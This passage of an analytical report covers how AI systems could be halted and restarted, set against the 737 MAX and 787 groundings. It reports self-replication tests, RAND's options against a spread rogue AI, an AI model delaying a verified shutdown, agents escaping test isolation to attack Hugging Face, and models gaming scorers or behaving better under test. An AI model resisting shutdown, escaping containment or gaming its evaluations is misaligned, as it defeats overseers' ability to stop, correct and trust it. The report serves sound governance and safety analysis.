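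In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks the problem into parts. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten attempts per task. The models were good at several technical steps but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running for long. The institute concluded that none of them was yet a credible threat.

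Both sets of results are old by the standards of the field, and the models of 2026 are much better at working with computers, so the results are best read as a minimum for what current models can do. Even so, passing tests of the separate steps in a laboratory is easier than completing them all in sequence while people are trying to prevent it. A copy also needs hardware. A model with a trillion parameters needs about eight expensive accelerators wherever it runs, and whoever pays for them may notice that they are busy. A small model could hide far more easily but would be less capable of doing harm.

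### Last-resort measures against an AI that has spread

If a dangerous system spread around the world, the ordinary ways of halting it would not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study for RAND, examines three measures a government might then take quickly and on its own. By contrast, Vermeer told USA Today that stopping an AI in a single building could be "trivially easy", because somebody can pull the plug.

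The most violent way to halt an AI that evades shutdown is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, each sending out an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. In 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime put out street lights in Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to destroy data centres would also destroy much of the equipment that hospitals, waterworks and telephone networks run on, and many people would die. Another nuclear power might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The measure could still fail, because a copy of the AI might survive in a shielded building or on the other side of the world.

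A government could instead try to shut down the internet by disrupting the system that routes traffic between networks, or by cutting cables. A single mistaken command took Facebook offline in 2021, but it affected only one company's network, and the internet consists of tens of thousands of networks under separate control. The Ukrainian news site 112.ua, summarizing the study, says that the number of cables and the built-in redundancy could make disconnection practically impossible. A partial shutdown would stop payments and deliveries and cut off many of the people responding to the emergency. Copies of the AI would keep running on the machines they already occupied, though they could not coordinate or spread as easily.

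The remaining measure is to release a specialized AI that hunts down the dangerous one. It would do the least damage if it worked, but it would have to enter computers all over the world without their owners' permission, and might disable equipment that people depend on. The dangerous AI might also exploit it. A government would need to build and test the specialized AI beforehand.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) summarises the study as finding that none of the three options is reliable. That seems right, and a government might reasonably decide that the first two would do more harm than any threat less extreme than the one the study assumes. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) observes that Claude and ChatGPT already run in many data centres, which makes today's models sound harder to stop than they are. In June 2026 Anthropic was able to cut off all users of two models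 on the day it received the order, because it controlled access to them wherever they ran. RAND's options matter only once a system is running in places that no cooperative operator controls, and no such case is publicly known.

### Designing systems that accept shutdown

Developers would prefer to avoid such emergencies by building systems that don't resist. The simplest idea is to penalize resistance heavily in training, but a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. A system that loses 1,000 points for evading shutdown still comes out ahead if evading lets it finish a task worth 1,001. Perez reports a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of values can make evasion always unacceptable. Designers would have to rank the stop command above every other objective.

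Another approach is to train systems to be neutral about how long they run. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, did this with agents that collect coins in simple computer games, and the agents learned to choose short and long games almost equally often. Thorstad objects that this neutrality reduces performance. If a short game yields 1 coin and a long one yields 10, an ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 10, while a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 5.5. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely resistance to shutdown is, and on how often agents doing real jobs can influence how long they run.

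Conitzer proposes making shutdown the system's main goal. Its useful work becomes a secondary goal, to pursue only if it can't get itself shut down. The designers put a shutdown button behind a deliberately moderate barrier and surround everything with a second barrier that is as strong as possible. A weak system can't reach the button, so the best it can do is its assigned work. A system with dangerous abilities can reach the button, and presses it.

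This reverses Omohundro's argument, because the better the system is at pursuing its goal, the sooner it stops. The approach also works without an overseer who can recognize the danger. But the goal needs careful wording, because a system that only had to be off might choose a destructive way to shut down, or misbehave until people switched it off. Conitzer therefore wants the shutdown to be quick and to affect the world as little as possible.

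He shows that the scheme would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous system if four assumptions hold. For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set must be enough to reach the button. Developers must raise abilities gradually, so that they test a system of intermediate strength before they build a dangerous one. The intermediate system must press the button immediately. The developers must then stop building stronger systems.

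The experiments on shutdown resistance cast doubt on the third assumption. Conitzer himself suggests that a system trained to complete every objective might delay its shutdown until it had finished the secondary objective, and Kimi K3 did something similar when it postponed a verified shutdown to submit its work. The fourth assumption is weaker still. A developer whose most valuable product has just switched itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner barrier and restart it. Competitors would be tempted to do the same, and each repetition would bring them closer to a system that can do serious harm.

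A shutdown might also come at a bad time. Conitzer imagines a system that works well for years without managing to reach its shutdown button, then one day reaches it, after people have come to depend on the system heavily. Its users could try to return to an earlier model. But if a newly published discovery had helped the system reach the button, the earlier model might be able to use the discovery too.

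## Finding the fault and deciding when to restart

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days, but the FAA took twenty months to let it fly again. After someone detects a danger and a regulator halts the fleet, investigators look for the cause, the maker designs a fix, regulators validate it, and the aircraft return on stated conditions. The steps after the halt are most of what distinguishes a grounding from a ban. Halting hosted AI models can be quick, but the later steps are harder to carry out for them, and a government that can't see how a halt would end has a reason not to order one.

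### The MAX's flight-control fault

The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit higher and farther forward. They make the control column feel lighter near a stall than US regulations allow. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

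MCAS measured that angle with a single sensor. If the sensor wrongly registered a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. Pilots could counter this with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, wherever it already was, so the pushes added up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone. On the Lion Air jet, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor.

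Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the fleet keep flying but ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure while it learned more. The Ethiopian crash came four months later. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) concluded that safety after such a failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. An AI developer who responds to a fault by telling users to check the output more carefully relies on much the same kind of remedy.

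The lasting repair was a complete replacement of the flight-control software, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). The new MCAS compares two sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It pushes the nose down only once each time the angle gets too steep, and never so far that the pilots can't recover with the control column. The review also found dangers that the accident investigations had not identified, including a very rare computer failure.

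FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on this work. A separate board, with specialists from NASA and the US Air Force, checked Boeing's changes, and airline pilots from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tried the new procedures. The FAA received about 230 public comments. Some objected to keeping MCAS, and others, including one from families of the Ethiopian crash victims, raised fundamental concerns about its design. The FAA kept MCAS after finding that the aircraft could fly and land safely with the system not working.

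Ethiopia's investigators had not finished when the FAA let the MAX return to service. The agency had their interim report and Indonesia's final report, and it understood the fault well enough to say what had to change.

### The 787's unexplained battery failures

In 2013 the FAA returned the Boeing 787 to service knowing much less. On 7 January, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. On 16 January, another battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the 787 that day. Its order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), allowed each aircraft to fly again once its operator had modified the battery system, or taken other action, by a method the agency approved, even if the investigation was unfinished.

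A hundred days later, the FAA (2013) issued the instruction that let the 787 fly again, while stating that neither American nor Japanese investigators had determined the cause of the battery failures. Boeing and the agency had considered every cause they thought possible and agreed on three layers of protection. Better insulation, wiring and charging would make each battery cell less likely to fail. More insulation between the cells would make a failure less likely to spread. If the whole battery failed anyway, a sealed steel enclosure would contain it, and a titanium duct would carry the heat and smoke out of the aircraft.

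Nineteen months after that, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the Boston fire began with a short circuit inside one cell, which then set off the other seven. IEEE Spectrum said a manufacturing defect or temperature spikes might have caused the short circuit. The battery's maker said the root cause "remains elusive", according to BEST Magazine.

So a regulator can end a grounding without knowing the cause, provided it can limit the consequences. This is encouraging for AI, where causes are often obscure. But the 787 is also a warning about trusting a maker's analysis. Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent, or release hot gas and fluid, about once in 10 million flight hours. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), it happened on two aircraft before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours. That is

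(2 ÷ 52,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000,000) ≈ 385

times the predicted rate. Boeing had also assumed that one overheating cell would not set off its neighbours, on the strength of a single test in 2006 in which the battery maker drove a nail into a cell. Several reviewers at Boeing and the FAA missed the weakness.

### Whether anyone notices the harm

An airliner crash is obvious, but harm from AI can be much harder to see. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, influenced bail and sentencing in American courts for years. No single decision looked like an accident, and the evidence of racial bias came from comparing thousands of decisions. Even then, the courts that heard challenges did not stop its use.

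Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit, for what had stopped harmful AI systems. He took 1,400 incidents and set aside 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped it in 209 of the other 241, and a technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in only 32.

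A stop was possible, at least in principle, in all 1,213 cases. In 340 of the cases where the system wasn't stopped, somebody could have stopped it but didn't. The other 632 lacked either the technology for a stop or the legal or institutional authority to make one happen. Which of these was missing depended on the harm.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
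|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The missing element was also technology in 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems, which pursue an objective over several steps with little supervision. But 23 of those 30 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, so the finding provides little evidence about the agents that a halt of general-purpose AI would have to stop.

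Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently did the first round of classification. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five. Two models can therefore share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who think differently. There is no agreement figure for the split between missing authority and missing technology. That split also depends on a rule that counts deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, although Perez notes in his scheme that nobody can reliably screen for them.

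The 80% figure also needs care because a catalogue of harms will mostly leave out systems that somebody stopped in time. Perez's rules also exclude a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete, so a shopping mall that put away its security robots days after one hit a child does not count as having stopped them. The MAX grounding does count, although both crashes had already happened. The study is best read as evidence that recorded AI harms seldom lead to a halt, and so seldom require anyone to set a condition for restarting.

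### Locating a fault in a trained model

Once someone has noticed an AI failure, investigators have some advantages over those who investigate air crashes. They can run the same model on the same input many times, while aviation investigators can't repeat a crash with the same aircraft. An agent may also leave a complete record of its messages and commands. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators published an account of the agents' actions within about six weeks. Perez wants the law to guarantee independent evaluators access to such evidence.

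Explaining why a model did something is harder than tracing the MAX's fault, which investigators could follow from a sensor to a rule in the software and then to the tail. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights that training adjusted together, and usually no single weight corresponds to a rule. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues contrast these weights with code that an engineer can debug. They acknowledge that researchers can sometimes find and activate patterns in the weights that go with certain inputs or outputs. But they argue that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

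They want governments to halt the advance towards superintelligence, so they have a reason to stress how little anyone understands. Developers do get some practical use from looking inside models, as OpenAI's small detectors of suspicious internal activity show. But a detector can alert staff to a suspicious pattern without showing them what to repair.

Developers can still change a model without understanding the fault. They can train it further on examples of better behaviour, but this may also alter other behaviour, so they have to repeat earlier tests. They can also abandon the model, and a regulator can force them to. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Outsiders can't easily confirm that every copy is gone, so the order relied on a sworn statement from the company.

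### Proving that the repair worked

Suppose a fault appears in a share *p* of a model's uses. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*),

which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. To be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than one use in a million, a tester therefore needs about three million tests without a failure. A service that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail up to 100 times a day.

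Testing alone could not have established Boeing's battery prediction either, since confirming a rate of one failure in 10 million hours would have taken 30 million hours of testing. Aircraft engineers get round this by reasoning from the design. A single bad sensor can't trigger the new MCAS because the software compares the readings from both sensors, and engineers can check that it does. An AI developer can run millions of tests far more cheaply than Boeing can run test flights, but has much less of a design to reason from. The developer's tests also cover only the kinds of situation somebody thought to include.

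Another difficulty is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this by design, but a model might learn it in training. Imagine a model that misbehaves in one real use out of 1,000 and never when it knows that it is in a test. If it recognizes 95% of tests, then 10,000 tests include only 500 that could reveal the fault. The chance that all of them pass is

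0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

The tester would then conclude, with apparent 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below 0.03%, when it was 0.1%. Running more tests helps less than making the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

These numbers are invented, but the concern has some basis. According to Scher and colleagues, current models tend to exploit unintended ways of scoring well, and to lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to focus mainly on how their test's scorer worked. Retraining a model like that might remove the fault, or it might only teach the model what the testers check.

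### Safety cases as a condition for restarting

A regulator could instead ask the developer to justify a restart with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A developer might argue that an agent can't attack outside companies because it has no route to the internet, and support this by showing that attempts to find one failed.

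The method suits AI because it can combine different kinds of evidence and doesn't require the developer to explain every weight. It also makes the developer responsible for showing that the system is safe. But a safety case is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. OpenAI's July test relied on isolation that its agents got around, and Boeing wrongly assumed that a battery fire would stay in one cell.

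The NTSB's recommendations after the 787 fire would apply well to AI. It wanted companies to identify and justify each important assumption, and wanted reviewers to be able to trace every safety requirement to the test that supported it. The FAA's draft guidance at the time added that a company that can't fully justify a critical assumption should build extra caution into the analysis or the design. For an AI agent, that could mean assuming it will get out of its test environment and making sure it finds nothing valuable outside.

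Somebody also has to judge the argument. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful results. OpenAI's pause in training was voluntary and the company could end it when it was satisfied, whereas Boeing could not decide for itself when the MAX was ready. None of the forty governance instruments that Perez surveyed gives a complete account of when a stopped AI system may resume.

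### Which AI faults resemble the MAX's

Some AI faults are at least as easy to repair as the MAX's. The agent program is ordinary software, so if it gives an agent access to the wrong account, an engineer can find the mistake, correct it and check the correction. If a new version of a model introduced the fault, the developer can often go back to the previous version, which Boeing could not do with an aircraft it had already built.

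A single demonstrated way round a model's safeguards also belongs here, because testers can reproduce it, try thousands of variations and measure how many still succeed. In June 2026, a new classifier dealt with one such bypass, and Fable 5 was available to the public again in less than three weeks. This fix was closer to the 787's steel enclosure than to the MAX's new software, because the classifier stood between the model and its users and did not have to remove anything from the weights.

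A harmful tendency that training has spread through a model's behaviour is quite different. If a model deceives its operators in some situations, the developer may be unable to identify those situations, and passing a test is weaker evidence because the model may recognize the test. Containment, the 787's solution, could still help, since an agent with few permissions can do limited damage whatever its tendencies. But unlike a battery, a capable agent may look for a way out and find one. Each permission the developer removes also makes the agent less useful, whereas a battery works just as well inside an enclosure.

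Sometimes a halted AI model has no fault to fix. Mythos 5 finds software flaws because its developer made it good at programming, and a criminal could use the same skill. Removing the skill would also take it away from the people who defend computer systems, so the realistic option is to decide who gets access. A restart then depends on how well the developer can control its customers, and a government can reopen access in stages, as one did in June.

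The broadest halt has the vaguest restart condition. Barnett and Scher think it could take decades of research to reach the "justified confidence" that would end their worldwide moratorium. Scher and colleagues cite a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus and strong public support for lifting it. These standards may be reasonable for so large a danger, but nobody can currently name the experiment that would end a halt on all frontier AI, whereas an airline with a grounded 787 knew which modification it was waiting for.
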